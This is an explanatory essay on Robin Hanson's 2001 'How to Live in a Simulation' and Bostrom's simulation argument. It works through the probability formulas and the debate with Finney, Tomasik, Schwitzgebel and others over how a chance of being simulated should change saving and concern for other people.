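# Robin Hanson's "How to Live in a Simulation": what to do if you might be simulated

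## Bostrom's simulation argument and the question Hanson asked

*How To Live In A Simulation* (2001) is a short essay by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about how a person should act if their world might be a computer simulation run by humanity's descendants. He argues that, other things equal, such a person should care less about the future and about other people, help the world look likely to grow rich, seek out pivotal events, be entertaining and praiseworthy, and keep any famous people nearby happy and interested.

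Films such as *The Matrix* had already made the idea of a simulated world popular, but the immediate prompt for Hanson's essay was a draft paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. Bostrom's simulation argument has a weaker conclusion, that at least one of three claims must be true, and only one of the three says that we are almost certainly in a simulation. A person can therefore accept the argument and reject the hypothesis, as Bostrom (2025) points out in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*.

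### Ancestor simulations

Bostrom's argument, set out in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), starts with what he calls "posthuman" civilizations, which have most of the technology that physical law allows and so would have enormous computing power. They might use it to run ancestor simulations, which simulate people like their own forebears in enough detail that the simulated people have experiences and notice nothing odd about their world.

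Bostrom openly assumes that simulated people would have experiences. His assumption rests on what philosophers call substrate-independence, the view that a mind does not have to run on a biological brain and that a silicon computer carrying out the right processes could be conscious too. He needs only a fairly modest version of this view, on which copying the computational structure of a human brain in fine detail, for instance down to the individual synapses (the junctions between nerve cells), would be enough to produce experience. He does not claim that a program would feel anything merely because it behaved like a person. He thinks this modest version is widely accepted and does not defend it at length. Dainton (2002) argues in *Innocence Lost* that we might well be living simulated lives even if computers cannot sustain consciousness.

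Bostrom's other starting point is that ancestor simulations would need only a small share of an advanced civilization's computing power. He estimates that one human brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He multiplies this by 100 billion people, fifty years of life each and thirty million seconds in a year, and gets 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations for the whole mental history of humankind. (The product is actually about ten times higher, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) A computer with the mass of a large planet, using only designs that engineers already understand in principle, could perform roughly 10⁴² operations per second. Even at the corrected upper figure, it could simulate all of human mental life in about fifteen millionths of a second. Simulating the environment would add little computation, because the simulators can leave out the inside of the Earth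 and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks.

### The formula and the three alternatives

Bostrom wants to know what share of all observers with human-type experiences live in simulations. He calls this share f_sim and builds it from three quantities:

- f_P, the fraction of civilizations at our level of technology that survive to become posthuman;
- f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilizations that want to run ancestor simulations, or contain individuals who want to and have the means;
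- N, the average number of ancestor simulations that each of these interested civilizations runs.

Let H be the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman. For every H people in an original history there are then, on average, f_P × f_I × N × H people in simulated ones. Divide the simulated people by everybody, and H cancels:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

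Suppose there are 1,000 civilizations at our level. If f_P is 0.1, 100 of them become posthuman, and if f_I is 0.01, one of those 100 runs ancestor simulations. If it runs 1,000 simulations, there are as many simulated histories as original ones, and f_sim is one half. If it runs 1,000,000, simulated histories outnumber the originals by a thousand to one and f_sim rises to 99.9%, even though f_P and f_I haven't changed. Bostrom made the same point in an email discussion of Hanson's essay in March 2001. He said simulations can be common even if few civilizations become posthuman, since each one that does may run a vast number.

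This is why the size of N matters so much. With N at a million, f_sim stays under 1% only if f_P multiplied by f_I is below about one in a hundred million, and on Bostrom's estimates a million simulations would be a trifling number. So at least one of these must be true:

1. Almost no civilization at our level reaches a posthuman stage (f_P ≈ 0), in which case humanity will very probably not reach it either.
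2. Almost no posthuman civilization is interested in running ancestor simulations (f_I ≈ 0).
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation (f_sim ≈ 1).

People who want to avoid the third alternative without predicting disaster tend to choose the second. This requires nearly all advanced civilizations to lose the desire to simulate their past, or to ban the practice and enforce the ban on every rich hobbyist. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, an article in the philosophy journal *Analysis*, tries to show that they would abstain. It argues that no civilization can be sure it is not itself simulated, and that starting a simulation inside a simulation might overload the underlying computers or provoke their owners into shutting down the outer simulation. Every would-be simulator would then hold back out of self-preservation. Bostrom replies in *The Simulation Argument*,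 his annotated guide to the debate, that the restraint would have to be very nearly universal. In the example above, one civilization in a thousand was enough to put 99.9% of observers in simulations, and a few people acting against their own civilization's interest could have the same effect.

The formula contained a mistake that went unnoticed for years. It uses one average population, H, for every civilization, but civilizations that never simulate anything might have far larger populations than those that do. Suppose one civilization of 100 trillion people dies out, while another becomes posthuman after only 100 billion and runs ten ancestor simulations. The formula gives f_sim as 83%, but the true figure is about 1%. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) found the error and offered two repairs in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, either of which restores the conclusion.

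Their first repair assumes that the populations do not differ by an astronomical factor. Even a factor of a million is tolerable. To exceed it, the civilizations that never simulate would need about 100 million billion people each, or 20 billion at a time for around 100 million years. The second repair counts only people at our point in history. Each of us could work out our rank by how close we were born to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and any history contains at most one person with a given rank. So even if the other civilizations were far more populous, they would not hold vastly more people in our position. The first repair seems sufficient on its own, because it allows such a large difference in population.

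### From a fraction of observers to a credence

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to move from a statistic about observers in general to what a person should believe about their own case. Suppose you knew that a share x of all people with experiences like ours are simulated, and you had no evidence that your own experiences were more or less likely than theirs to be simulated. Then your credence that you are in a simulation, meaning the probability you give to that claim, should also be x. In symbols, Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x.

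Bostrom's analogy is a stretch of DNA that has no visible effects. If 30% of the population carry it and you have never had a gene test, you should think it 30% likely that you carry it. Carriers and non-carriers have different thoughts and lives, but you can't use those differences to work out which group you are in, because none of them has any known link to the DNA. Bostrom adds that if nearly everybody lives in a simulation and everybody bets that they do, nearly everybody wins.

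Bostrom's indifference principle applies only where people lack the relevant information. It does not require them to spread their belief evenly over any theories they are ignorant about. It also differs from the assumption behind the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last by having each person reason as a random draw from all humans who will ever live. That reasoning involves setting aside what people know about their place in history. The indifference principle is still the step that critics have attacked. By Bostrom's account, the philosopher Brian Weatherson accepts the simulation argument up to this principle, then rejects every reading of it that he can find. Bostrom replied that Weatherson had misread the principle.

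Even if a reader accepts the principle, their final credence depends on how much they believe each of the three alternatives. In 2003 Bostrom advised dividing belief roughly evenly among them. In the 2025 FAQ he gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" but prefers not to name a figure, partly because a figure would look more precise than it is. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* attributes a 2005 estimate of about 20% to him and a 2022 estimate of about 25% to the philosopher David Chalmers.

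### How the two papers came about

Bostrom worked out the argument while he was a lecturer at Yale. He says he tried a rough version on colleagues over coffee at conferences for a couple of years, to mild interest, before he realized on a walk to the gym how to make it rigorous. Hanson read a draft that was circulating privately by March 2001.

On 13 March Hanson linked to his essay in a post to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform the human condition. He wrote that the idea of living in a simulation had become popular in film and fiction, but that he had never seen anyone take it seriously enough to ask how people should live if it were true.

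Someone on the same list had already asked a similar question. Within hours, the programmer Hal Finney replied with *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (Finney, 2001), which reproduced a message that another member, Lee Corbin, had sent in February 1996 under the title "The VR Solipsist". Corbin asked how your behavior would change if a person from outside convinced you that your whole experience was already virtual reality. He thought his own behavior would become a good deal more selfish. Hanson granted that Corbin had taken the idea seriously but disagreed with some of his assessments. An important difference between the two questions is that Corbin's character has learned for certain that the world is virtual, while Hanson's reader only suspects it.

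Bostrom joined the thread that evening with *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* (Bostrom, 2001), which stated the three alternatives in nearly their published form. He responded to Hanson's half-joking remark that the more we want our descendants to be rich, the more we should hope we are in a simulation. Bostrom thought the second alternative was the best one to hope for, because simulators might well end a simulation once its inhabitants became posthuman and took a lot of computing power to simulate.

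Hanson revised the essay on 26 June. An example about film extras in the revised text also appears, nearly word for word, in his reply to Finney, so their exchange probably influenced the revision. He thanks Bostrom, Corbin and Finney for comments. The essay came out that September as volume 7 of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal. The people involved were a small circle. Walker, the journal's editor-in-chief, announced the publication to the Extropians list (Walker 2001, *The Journal of Evolution and Technology*), and both Hanson and Bostrom thank him in their papers. Hanson and Bostrom had also edited the journal, according to *Celebrating our past, imagining our future* (2008), a note by a later editor.

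Bostrom finished his paper only in December 2001. That month he told the list, in *New website* (Bostrom 2001), that the version it had been discussing was "leaked". The *Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper in 2003, so Hanson's reflections were in print before the argument that prompted them. Bostrom cites them in a footnote as the work of another author who had seen an earlier version. Bostrom's published paper dates its first version to May 2001, but Hanson cites a draft from March, so the May date presumably belongs to a later draft.

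### What Hanson needs from Bostrom

Bostrom asks how likely it is that we are simulated, while Hanson asks how that possibility should affect our conduct, which requires very little of Bostrom's argument. Hanson's premise is that if you give any probability above zero to your descendants making simulations that contain people like you who don't know they are simulated, you should give some probability above zero to being in one now. That possibility matters to your choices if your actions would have different consequences in a simulation and you care about the difference. Hanson's question arises even if Bostrom's third alternative is false. If N = 1 in the formula, with f_P and f_I as before, about one observer in a thousand lives in a simulation. Someone who gives that probability to being simulated still has reason to ask Hanson's question, though the answer will carry less weight.

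Bostrom says in his FAQ that if we knew the fraction of people who are simulated to be tiny but not zero, we might be unable to rule out being in a simulation, but that this would not be very interesting to learn. His argument matters to Hanson because it gives a reason to think the credence that we are simulated may be large. Hanson's essay gives the same reasoning in words. Wealthy descendants who last a long time and like to simulate their past would make many simulated people for each original one, so anyone who expects such descendants should suspect that they are already simulated themselves.

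Someone can accept Bostrom's argument without accepting Hanson's advice. In a July 2001 message to the Extropians list, Chris Hibbert, whom Hanson thanks for comments, called the argument plausible but saw no reason in it to change our behavior (Hibbert 2001). Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak and partly outweighed by others.

Bostrom and Hanson also have different simulations in mind. Bostrom's formula counts ancestor simulations, each of which covers the mental history of a whole species. Hanson's simulations include a single party staged for one guest from the future, and role-playing games in which some of the players are real people who have forgotten that they are playing. Those players would be conscious even if computers can't be, so this part of Hanson's case does not need substrate-independence. But Bostrom's formula doesn't estimate how common such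 parties and games would be. Any credence a reader takes from his argument is therefore credence in living through a simulated human history, while most of Hanson's advice is for people in much smaller simulations.

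## How a chance of being simulated becomes advice

Hanson thought the mere possibility of being simulated has practical consequences. He noticed that many people assumed otherwise because nobody has found clues that our world is false, like those the hero of *The Matrix* finds and acts on. But people often act on possibilities for which they have no specific evidence. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance without any sign of a fire.

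### Weighing each act over the worlds you might be in

Hanson's rule is the one economists ordinarily use for choices under uncertainty. You list the worlds you might be living in, work out how well an act would turn out in each, weight each result by the probability of that world, and add the results up. The best act is the one with the highest total. If p is your credence that you are simulated, the value of an act is

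V = (1 − p) × (its value if you are not simulated) + p × (its value if you are)

The formula shows why the possibility of being simulated affects some choices and not others. If brushing your teeth is better than not brushing them by the same amount in both kinds of world, p makes no difference to the choice. If the amounts differ, the simulated world counts for more as p rises. A very small p will therefore change only choices that were already nearly balanced, or choices with enormous stakes inside the simulation.

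Hanson uses "should" to mean only what would satisfy the usual human preferences. People want to live longer and avoid pain, they want the same for others, and they like to be well thought of and to have influence. His advice is about how to get these things, and he leaves aside whether people ought to want them.

Even so, the advice depends on which of these goals comes first. Finney pointed out that several of Hanson's suggestions assume that a simulated person wants to keep the simulation running as long as possible. Such a person might instead want the simulators to rerun it as often, or in as many variations, as possible, or might hope to persuade them to copy its inhabitants into the real world. Someone who wanted many reruns could reasonably prefer a short, memorable simulation to a long, dull one.

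### Guessing at the simulators' purposes

To fill in the second half of the formula, a person needs some idea of what kind of simulation they might be in. Hanson bases his idea on the simulations, games and stories people make today and why they make them. He expects our descendants to run some historical simulations for scholarship, to learn what happened or what would have happened under other conditions. He guesses that many more, "perhaps the vast majority", will be for storytelling and entertainment. He admits that the mix will differ from today's in ways nobody can foresee, and claims only that the analogy gives "a rough guide to action".

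A simulation's purpose matters because it affects how much of the world the simulators include. If every simulation were an exact and complete copy of human history, including its whole future, your savings would grow and your neighbor would feel pain just as in the original, and nearly all your reasons for acting would still apply. Hanson finds an exception only for people who want to influence "real" history or to have "real" people think well of them. If they are in a simulation, they can do this only by affecting whoever is watching, which is harder than they suppose.

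Complete copies take a lot of computing power, though, and today's simulations save computing power by limiting detail. Engineers who simulate a vibrating airplane wing compute it in finer detail where it bends most. Varying the detail is harder in a role-playing game with real people in it, so such games tend to have edges, places and times at which the simulated world stops. A limited simulation, one that covers only part of the world or of history in full detail, gives its inhabitants many more reasons to act differently.

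Hanson's example is a party at the turn of the millennium, simulated so that one guest from the future can attend. The simulation might last a single night and contain only the people in the building and a few others visible from its windows. If the guest got restless and went for a walk, the computer might erase the partygoers and use its capacity to simulate people on the street. A simulated partygoer who knew this and wanted to live would try to stop anyone from leaving and would make sure everyone had a good time. They would also have less reason to save for retirement or send money to the poor in Ethiopia, because they would never retire and the simulation would not include Ethiopia.

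As Hanson says, nobody knows anything so specific about their own situation. His advice therefore applies only if the consequences, averaged over all the simulations you might be in, still push your decision in the same direction. If you knew you were in a simulation of a party that ends at dawn, you would have a reason to spend your savings. Whether the mere possibility of being simulated is a reason to spend them depends on how many simulations are like that party and how many run for decades.

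### A decision about savings

Some invented figures show how the rule works. You can have 100 units of something you value now, or 120 units in thirty years if the world still exists. Say the world has a 95% chance of lasting that long if it is not a simulation and a 20% chance if it is. The value of waiting is then

120 × [0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.20 × p] = 114 − 90p

Someone who is sure they are not simulated should wait, because 114 is more than 100. Waiting is still worth 105 at a credence of 10%, but it is worth only 87 at 30%, so someone with that credence should take the 100 now. The two options are equal when 114 − 90p = 100, at a credence of about 15.6%. So a person can think they are quite unlikely to be simulated and still have reason to change their plans.

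The 20% survival figure is an average over simulations, most of them short. If half of all simulations lasted as reliably as an unsimulated world and the other half had a 20% chance of lasting, the average would be 57.5%, and the flip point would rise to about 31%. The decision therefore depends on your credence that you are in a short simulation, which can be much lower than your credence that you are in any simulation.

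### How large the credence is

Published estimates of the chance of being simulated fall on both sides of the point where the advice changes. *Why Make a Matrix?* (Bostrom, 2005) called 20% reasonable. At that probability, waiting is worth 96, so the saver should take the money now.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a large, stable simulation would leave most everyday beliefs true. The simulations that would upset our plans are those that contain only one room or city, began minutes ago, or will soon end. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *1% Skepticism*, puts the chance of being in one of these at about 0.1%, give or take a factor of ten. He sees little reason to assume, as some writers do, that simulated worlds would mostly be large and durable, since it might be just as easy to produce people from templates in small, brief ones. He also holds that someone who gives all radically skeptical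 possibilities, including dreams, a combined chance of about 1% should live a little differently from someone who ignores them.

In the savings example, a credence of 0.1% would make very little difference, lowering the value of waiting from 114 to 113.9. Only savers whose reward for waiting is between about 105.26 and 105.35 units would change their minds, and for them the two options were already almost equal.

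In a later blog post, Hanson tried to estimate the chance of being simulated with a model of how interest in the past fades. Unlike Bostrom's formula, which counts whole histories, the model counts simulated people, so it can also include conscious guests at a staged party.

The model assumes that the population grows exponentially forever at a rate g, so that t units of time from now it is e^(gt) times its present size. Two further numbers describe the simulators:

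- a, the fraction of the population at any time that consists of simulated ancestors;
- b, how fast interest in the past fades compared with how fast the population grows. The share of simulated ancestors who belong to the era t units before the simulators' own falls off as e^(−bgt).

For those shares to add up to one over the whole past, the share for each unit of time must be bg × e^(−bgt). The simulators who live t units after us will therefore make this many simulated people of our era, for each person alive today:

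a × e^(gt) × bg × e^(−bgt) = abg × e^(−(b−1)gt)

Population growth pushes the number up and fading interest pushes it down. If b is greater than 1, fading wins, and the sum over all future times is finite:

F = a·b/(b − 1)

If there are F simulated people of our era for each original person, someone who seems to live now has a chance S = F/(F + 1) of being an ancestor simulation.

Hanson works out two cases with b = 1.2, meaning that interest falls by about 1.2% for each 1% of population growth. If 10% of people at any time are simulated ancestors, F is 0.6 and S is 3/8. If 0.1% are, F is 0.006 and S is about 0.6%. He expects future economies to spend only a small fraction of their resources on simulating ancestors, and concludes that we are most likely not ancestor simulations. Both cases support that conclusion because S is below one half in each, though they lead to opposite advice for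 the saver.

| Estimate | Credence | Value of waiting, against 100 now |
|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel, small or unstable simulations only | 0.1% | 113.9 |
| Hanson's model, a = 0.001 | 0.6% | 113.5 |
| Bostrom, any simulation | 20% | 96 |
| Hanson's model, a = 0.1 | 37.5% | 80 |

Hanson's conclusion depends on b being greater than 1. If interest fades no faster than the population grows, the sum has no limit and S goes to 1, much as in Bostrom's third alternative. To estimate how fast interest fades, Hanson looks at how often books mention particular past years. Mentions of 1880 took 32 years to drop by half and mentions of 1973 took only ten, while world population has doubled roughly every 40 to 60 years over the last century. Taken at face value, these figures imply that b is between 1.25 and 6. Some of the early drop comes from news losing its relevance, so interest may fade more slowly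 later, but Hanson thinks the decline still outpaces population growth after a century.

A reader of the post doubted that the decline would continue at the same rate indefinitely. The reader argued that physics textbooks a billion years from now will still have to describe protons, and histories of science will still have to cover the people who discovered them, however many people are alive by then. Hanson answered that little historical effort is spread evenly over past eras and that most of it does not go into detailed simulations. His answer supports a small a more than it supports b > 1. Within the model, a small a is fairly good protection for his conclusion. With a at 0.001, b would have to fall below about 1.005 before S reached the saver's flip point. But a small a would not be enough if interest stopped fading altogether while the population kept growing.

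The basic model also assumes that people can already make ancestor simulations. If they must wait a further time c, F shrinks:

F = a·b/(b − 1) × e^(−(b−1)gc)

With b = 1.2, the delay has only a moderate effect. If the population grew tenfold before the first simulation, the 3/8 case would fall only to about 27%. The population would have to grow about 370-fold to bring it below the saver's flip point. With b = 6, a single doubling of the population would cut F by a factor of 32.

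Hanson gives less mathematical reasons in *Sim Argument Confidence*, a post built around a Twitter poll he ran in August 2020. People today spend very little time on simulations of ordinary farmers or foragers. They do make games and stories about some ancient societies, such as Greece and Rome, but these are the ones most like ours or with the most influence on it. Our descendants may evolve to be quite unlike us and prefer simulations of creatures like themselves. If they also live near subsistence, and a conscious simulated person needs nearly as many resources as one of them, they could support few such people for entertainment. He allows for an exception if our era turns out to be especially interesting.

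Most poll respondents were even more skeptical, with a median estimate of a 0.11% chance that they were living in a simulation. The poll's numbers are rough, however, since the same curve-fitting method gave an impossible median of 347% for the claim that future people will be unable to make simulations.

These later arguments are in tension with the 2001 essay, in which Hanson guessed at the simulators' purposes by assuming they would be somewhat like ours. He now expects our descendants to be rather different from us. The two views can be reconciled, because descendants unlike us would seldom simulate us. If we are in a simulation, its makers probably belong to the minority who still share some of our tastes. The later view therefore mainly reduces p, and changes less about Hanson's picture of what a simulation of us would be like.

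### Do the possible motives cancel out?

Finney raised his main objection on the day the essay appeared, and it would apply however large p was. He counted 21 uses of "if" in the essay and thought that, for almost every point, the simulators could plausibly have a motive that led to the opposite conclusion. Hanson advises people to help their world look as though it will become rich, because the simulators' own history led to wealth. Finney replied that the simulators might be exploring alternative histories and be bored by a world that followed the familiar path. Or they might be forcing events along a set course while they studied social details, so our efforts wouldn't change the outcome. He thought it was "virtually impossible" to draw any meaningful conclusions about what to do.

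In terms of the formula, Finney claims that the gains and losses from an act cancel out across the different simulations we might be in. If they do, the term that p multiplies is zero, and even someone certain of being simulated would have no reason to act differently.

Hanson replied to Finney the same day that people raise similar objections to most discussions of the future, including those about colonizing other stars. He said the concern was fair, but that "we should do the best we can" and concentrate on the predictions that deserve the most confidence. This is a sensible general policy, but he did not say which of his own predictions deserved the most confidence.

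Finney is right that an opposite motive is usually easy to imagine, but two opposite motives cancel only if they are about equally likely and matter about equally. The motives behind the advice about wealth seem to meet that condition, because nobody has much idea whether simulators would prefer a faithful history or an altered one. The savings example fits less well. A scholar, an artist and a tourist would all have to pay for computing time, so each has some reason to keep a simulation short. The unsimulated world in the example also has a 95% chance of surviving already, so long-lasting simulations could weaken the case for spending now but could hardly justify saving more. Hanson's advice is better supported when it depends on the cost of simulations than when it depends on the simulators' tastes.

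Bostrom's view is close to Finney's and has changed little since his first drafts. In May 2001 Bostrom wrote that the implications of living in a simulation were "relatively few" for the time being, and in the published paper of 2003 he called them "not all that radical". He thought the best way to learn how the simulators have set up our world is to study it with ordinary science, and that any changes to our beliefs should be slight because we understand posthuman minds so poorly.

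Bostrom was blunter with the press. In *Life's a sim and then you're deleted*, a short article in *New Scientist*, Brooks (2002) quotes him as saying that anyone who changed their life over the idea would be "a mad loony". Bostrom told the magazine that the "least misleading advice" would be to carry on as before, since we have no direct access to how the simulators arranged things. Brooks makes the disagreement look wider than it is by presenting Hanson as wanting people to change their behavior radically, when Hanson's essay attaches "all else equal" to most of its advice.

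In the 2005 essay where he suggested a credence of 20%, Bostrom also says that we should live in a simulation much as we would outside one. He disagrees with Hanson because he thinks we know almost nothing about why anyone would build our world, not because he thinks p is too small to matter. If we did know, he thinks, the practical consequences might be major. Yet in the same essay he reasons from present motives much as Hanson does. He suggests that future historians, artists and tour operators might want simulated worlds, and that we should expect many such worlds if future people are anything like us. If present motives are good enough evidence that simulations would exist, they should also be some evidence, though weaker, of what the simulations would be like.

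Bostrom gives Hanson more credit in his 2025 FAQ, where he grants that the considerations may be sound, though weak and partly outweighed. He doesn't say which of Hanson's suggestions he thinks are sound. He himself recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals. He allows that the possibility of being simulated may have many weak or subtle implications, each of which counts for less because we may not be simulated. But he thinks it plausible that this possibility is important for machine superintelligence, both to how people should build it and to what it might then choose to do.

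## Caring less about the future and about other people

Hanson's advice to "live more for today" depends on how long simulations last. His advice to care less about other people depends on how many of the people in a simulation have experiences.

### Why simulations might stop early

In his essay, Hanson says only that if few simulations run through all of human history, our world is more likely to end soon than if it were not simulated. He says this holds even for someone who has very little idea how long a typical simulation lasts. Two days after posting the essay, he explained why he expected few simulations to run that long, in an exchange with Robert Bradbury, whose estimate of a planet-sized computer's speed Bostrom used in the simulation argument.

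Hanson wrote that a simulation would very rarely continue until the people inside it began running large simulations of their own. Bradbury thought simulators might have several reasons to let one continue, such as learning how often civilizations survive the singularity, a predicted period of runaway technological change, or what leads some to give up dangerous technologies. Like Bostrom, he thought computing power would be no obstacle.

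Hanson granted in reply that many simulations might run all the way through, but argued that the later part of such a run would take vastly more resources than the earlier part. Simulators could therefore run many more variations on our period than on a period advanced enough to have simulations of its own. To judge whether their simulation will continue, people need to know what share of the simulations of their own period continue.

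Suppose a long run costs 1,000 times as much as one that stops soon after our time. If simulators spend equal sums on each kind, they get 1,000 short runs for every long one, so only about 1 simulation in 1,000 continues. If they spend 99% of the money on long runs, about 9% continue. They would have to spend 99.9% on long runs for half to continue. A long future would therefore be likely only if simulators spent almost their whole budget for Bradbury's reasons.

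The argument assumes that computing power is scarce. Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, considers simulators with no such limit, who might run whole histories and look at whichever parts interested them. He argues that the civilizations inside those histories would probably run short simulations of their own, and that most people like us would live in those. He expects many simulations to be short-lived and a few to last, as with companies or the processes on a computer.

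The argument from computing demands is a better reason to discount humanity's far future than to discount the next thirty years. A simulation's demands rise steeply only when the civilization inside it starts computing on a vast scale. Bostrom notes that simulating our machines might eventually take more computing power than simulating our brains, but he also calls our present computing power negligible by posthuman standards.

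The danger to a person's retirement comes from simulations that are short for other reasons, like Hanson's party. Dainton expects future people to make frequent simulated visits to the past for history lessons and entertainment, but he doubts many will want to spend much of their lives there. He therefore counts simulated experience in days. The world's six billion people lived just over two trillion days in 2002. If future visitors spend as many days in simulated versions of that year, a day that seems to belong to 2002 has an even chance of being simulated.

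### Does being simulated promise a longer history?

Finney suggested, in what Hanson called a "good point," that being simulated might be good news about the future. Human history may end soon if we are not in a simulation. But if our descendants are simulating us, it has lasted long enough for simulations to become common, so we should be more optimistic about living a long time.

He may have conceded too much, because Finney's argument shows only that the simulators' history is long. Our future would depend on how long they kept our simulation running. As Bostrom told Finney the same day, a few surviving civilizations could run many simulations and end each one before it needed a lot of computing power.

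In the earlier example of 1,000 civilizations, an unsimulated person belongs to a civilization with a 10% chance of a posthuman future. If 1 simulation in 1,001 continues, a simulated person's world has a chance of about 0.1%, a hundredth of that. But if only one civilization in 10,000 became posthuman, the simulated person would have the better prospects, by about ten to one. Finney's optimism is therefore justified only if civilizations are more likely to destroy themselves than simulators are to switch off their simulations, and nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

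Finney also pointed out that the world seems to be getting faster, more complex and more interesting, which suggests that the simulation still has some way to go. Hanson replied that this applies only if the simulators care about the world as a whole. The guest at his simulated party might end the simulation when the party got dull, whatever was happening elsewhere. A more complex world would also take more computing power to simulate, so this trend could equally suggest that the end is near.

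A person and their simulation may not end at the same time. Hanson's partygoers could disappear while their simulation continued. Dainton describes visitors whose brain implants temporarily replace their real memories with false ones. These visitors would outlive the simulation and return to another life, so they have little reason to fear its end, although they would lose any money they had saved in it.

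When the possibility of being simulated does give a person reason to discount their own future, a small credence in it justifies only a very small discount. Schwitzgebel describes being evenly torn one spring day between reading Borges in his garden and pulling up weeds. He gives each option a value of 3, with most of the benefit of reading coming immediately and all of the benefit of weeding coming later. He then supposes there is a 1% chance that he is dreaming, in a brief simulation or otherwise badly wrong about his situation, and that the later benefits would then have only a 50% chance of arriving. This makes reading worth 2.995 and weeding 2.980, and he chose to read.

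### Helping people in many simulations at once

Hanson concludes that people should care less about humanity's future. Tomasik, a researcher concerned with reducing suffering, draws a more generous lesson from the same premise. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and some of them think that nearly all the value of our actions lies in their effects over the coming billions of years. Tomasik is responding to this view, and he calls its extreme form "far-future fanaticism".

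Tomasik asks you to think of yourself as all your copies at once, meaning every brain or program that makes the same decisions you do. If you decide to help someone today, your copies in short simulations also help someone. Only the unsimulated copies can affect the far future, but all of them can do some good now.

His model compares L, the value of working for the far future, with S, the value of helping in the near term. Let N be the amount of experience that a civilization about to colonize space will go on to produce with its computers, on average. Let E be the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two. Tomasik measures both in years of typical human experience. Three more numbers complete the model:

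- T is how much more it matters to influence a year of far-future experience than a year of present experience, since digital minds may have more intense feelings that are easier to control. He sets it at 10,000.
- D is a discount for the difficulty of doing good at such a distance. He sets it at 1/1,000, made up of a factor of 10 for not knowing which actions will help and a factor of 100 for later generations and machines overriding our choices.
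- F is the share of all far-future experience that belongs to full simulations of planets at about our stage. He sets it at one in a million.

For each unsimulated copy of you, far-future work is worth N × T × D. Near-term help is worth E, but there are also F × N/E simulated copies giving the same help, so its total value is E × (1 + F × N/E). Dividing one by the other gives

L/S = T·D / (E/N + F)

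Tomasik thinks E/N may be smaller than 10⁻³⁰, so it hardly affects the result as long as F is much larger. With his figures,

L/S ≈ T·D/F = 10⁴ × 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁶ = 10⁷

Work on the far future is still ten million times as valuable as near-term help. But if there were no simulations, F would be zero and the ratio would be about 10³¹, so simulations reduce it by 24 orders of magnitude. Most of this reduction remains even for someone who gives only a 1% chance to F being anywhere near one in a million, since they would get a ratio of roughly 10⁹.

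The result depends heavily on T, which Tomasik bases on the guess that 0.01% of far-future experience might be 100 million times as intense as ours. If far-future experience were no more intense or controllable than ours, T would be 1 and the ratio would fall to 1,000. Near-term help would then be the better choice only if full simulations of planets like ours made up more than a thousandth of all far-future experience. Tomasik says other inputs could reverse his result. He favors a mixture of near-term work, far-future work and research into the question.

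A different reply is that people should act as if they were unsimulated, because their choices have the largest effects in that case. Tomasik quotes Michael Vassar's comparison with a man who believes he is Napoleon. Nearly everyone who believes this is in a mental institution, but Vassar thinks the man should still behave like Napoleon, since the real Napoleon's decisions matter so much. Tomasik answers that this works only for someone who thinks of themselves as a single copy, because a person deciding for all their copies also has enormous stakes in the near term.

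On Tomasik's own figures, though, Vassar's practical advice still holds, because far-future work is still more valuable than the alternative. Hanson's discount affects the advice even less. A person who thinks it 20% likely that they are in a simulation with no far future should value far-future work 20% less, but that won't change their choice if they thought the work was millions of times more valuable than the alternative. Vassar's reply does not apply to private plans such as a pension, because not being simulated doesn't make a pension enormously more valuable.

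### Extras, recordings and missing minds

Simulations multiply Tomasik's near-term help only if the people receiving it in each one can feel the benefit. Hanson thinks many of them might not. Very simple programs might make some figures in a crowd wiggle and mumble "peas and carrots", as film extras supposedly once did. The behavior of people far from the action might come from statistics gathered in earlier simulations, or from stored recordings of people simulated before. Hanson assumes his readers care less about these fake people, and concludes that readers should care less about how their actions affect the rest of the world.

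Corbin had gone much further in 1996. He wrote that if he learned his world was virtual, he would "completely disregard the feelings of others". He would stay polite at work, because he could still lose his job and starve. But he would put off an old friend who was looking forward to a visit, stop worrying about the poor and the sick, and try to improve the world only where it benefited him.

Corbin's conclusion requires everyone else to be fake, but that does not follow from the world being virtual. Bostrom's ancestor simulations contain billions of people who suffer as much as anyone. Finney later defended this point against Bradbury, who had drawn a "critical distinction" between self-conscious beings in basic reality and simulated ones. According to Bradbury's reply, Finney held that the two were not fundamentally different and that simulated beings deserve the same consideration.

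Finney's first objection to Hanson concerned philosophical zombies, which act as if they were conscious but are not. Many philosophers argue that zombies are impossible, and if they are right, being in a simulation can't make our neighbors more likely to be zombies. Hanson replied that he "had in mind much cruder things". An extra does not have to pass for a person at close range. This answers Finney, but it also limits the advice to people you never examine closely, since a friend you have talked to for years can't be a figure that wiggles and mumbles.

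For your friends to be fake too, the simulation would have to contain very few minds and some much more convincing imitations. Bostrom calls a simulation of one person's life a "me-simulation" and the imitation people in it "shadow-people". He doubts that shadow-people would take much less computing power than real ones, or even that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. He also points out that most simulated people would live in me-simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor simulations, which have 100 billion people each, by about 100 billion to one. At a billion to one, only about 1% of simulated people would live in me-simulations.

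This ratio is easier to reach than it sounds. If the computing power a simulation needs depends mainly on how many conscious minds it contains, and shadow-people need almost none, then 100 billion me-simulations need about as much as one ancestor simulation. Simulators who devoted equal computing power to each kind would produce exactly the ratio Bostrom names. His first doubt therefore matters more than the ratio, because me-simulations lose most of their advantage if shadow-people need a lot of computing power.

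### How small a simulation could be

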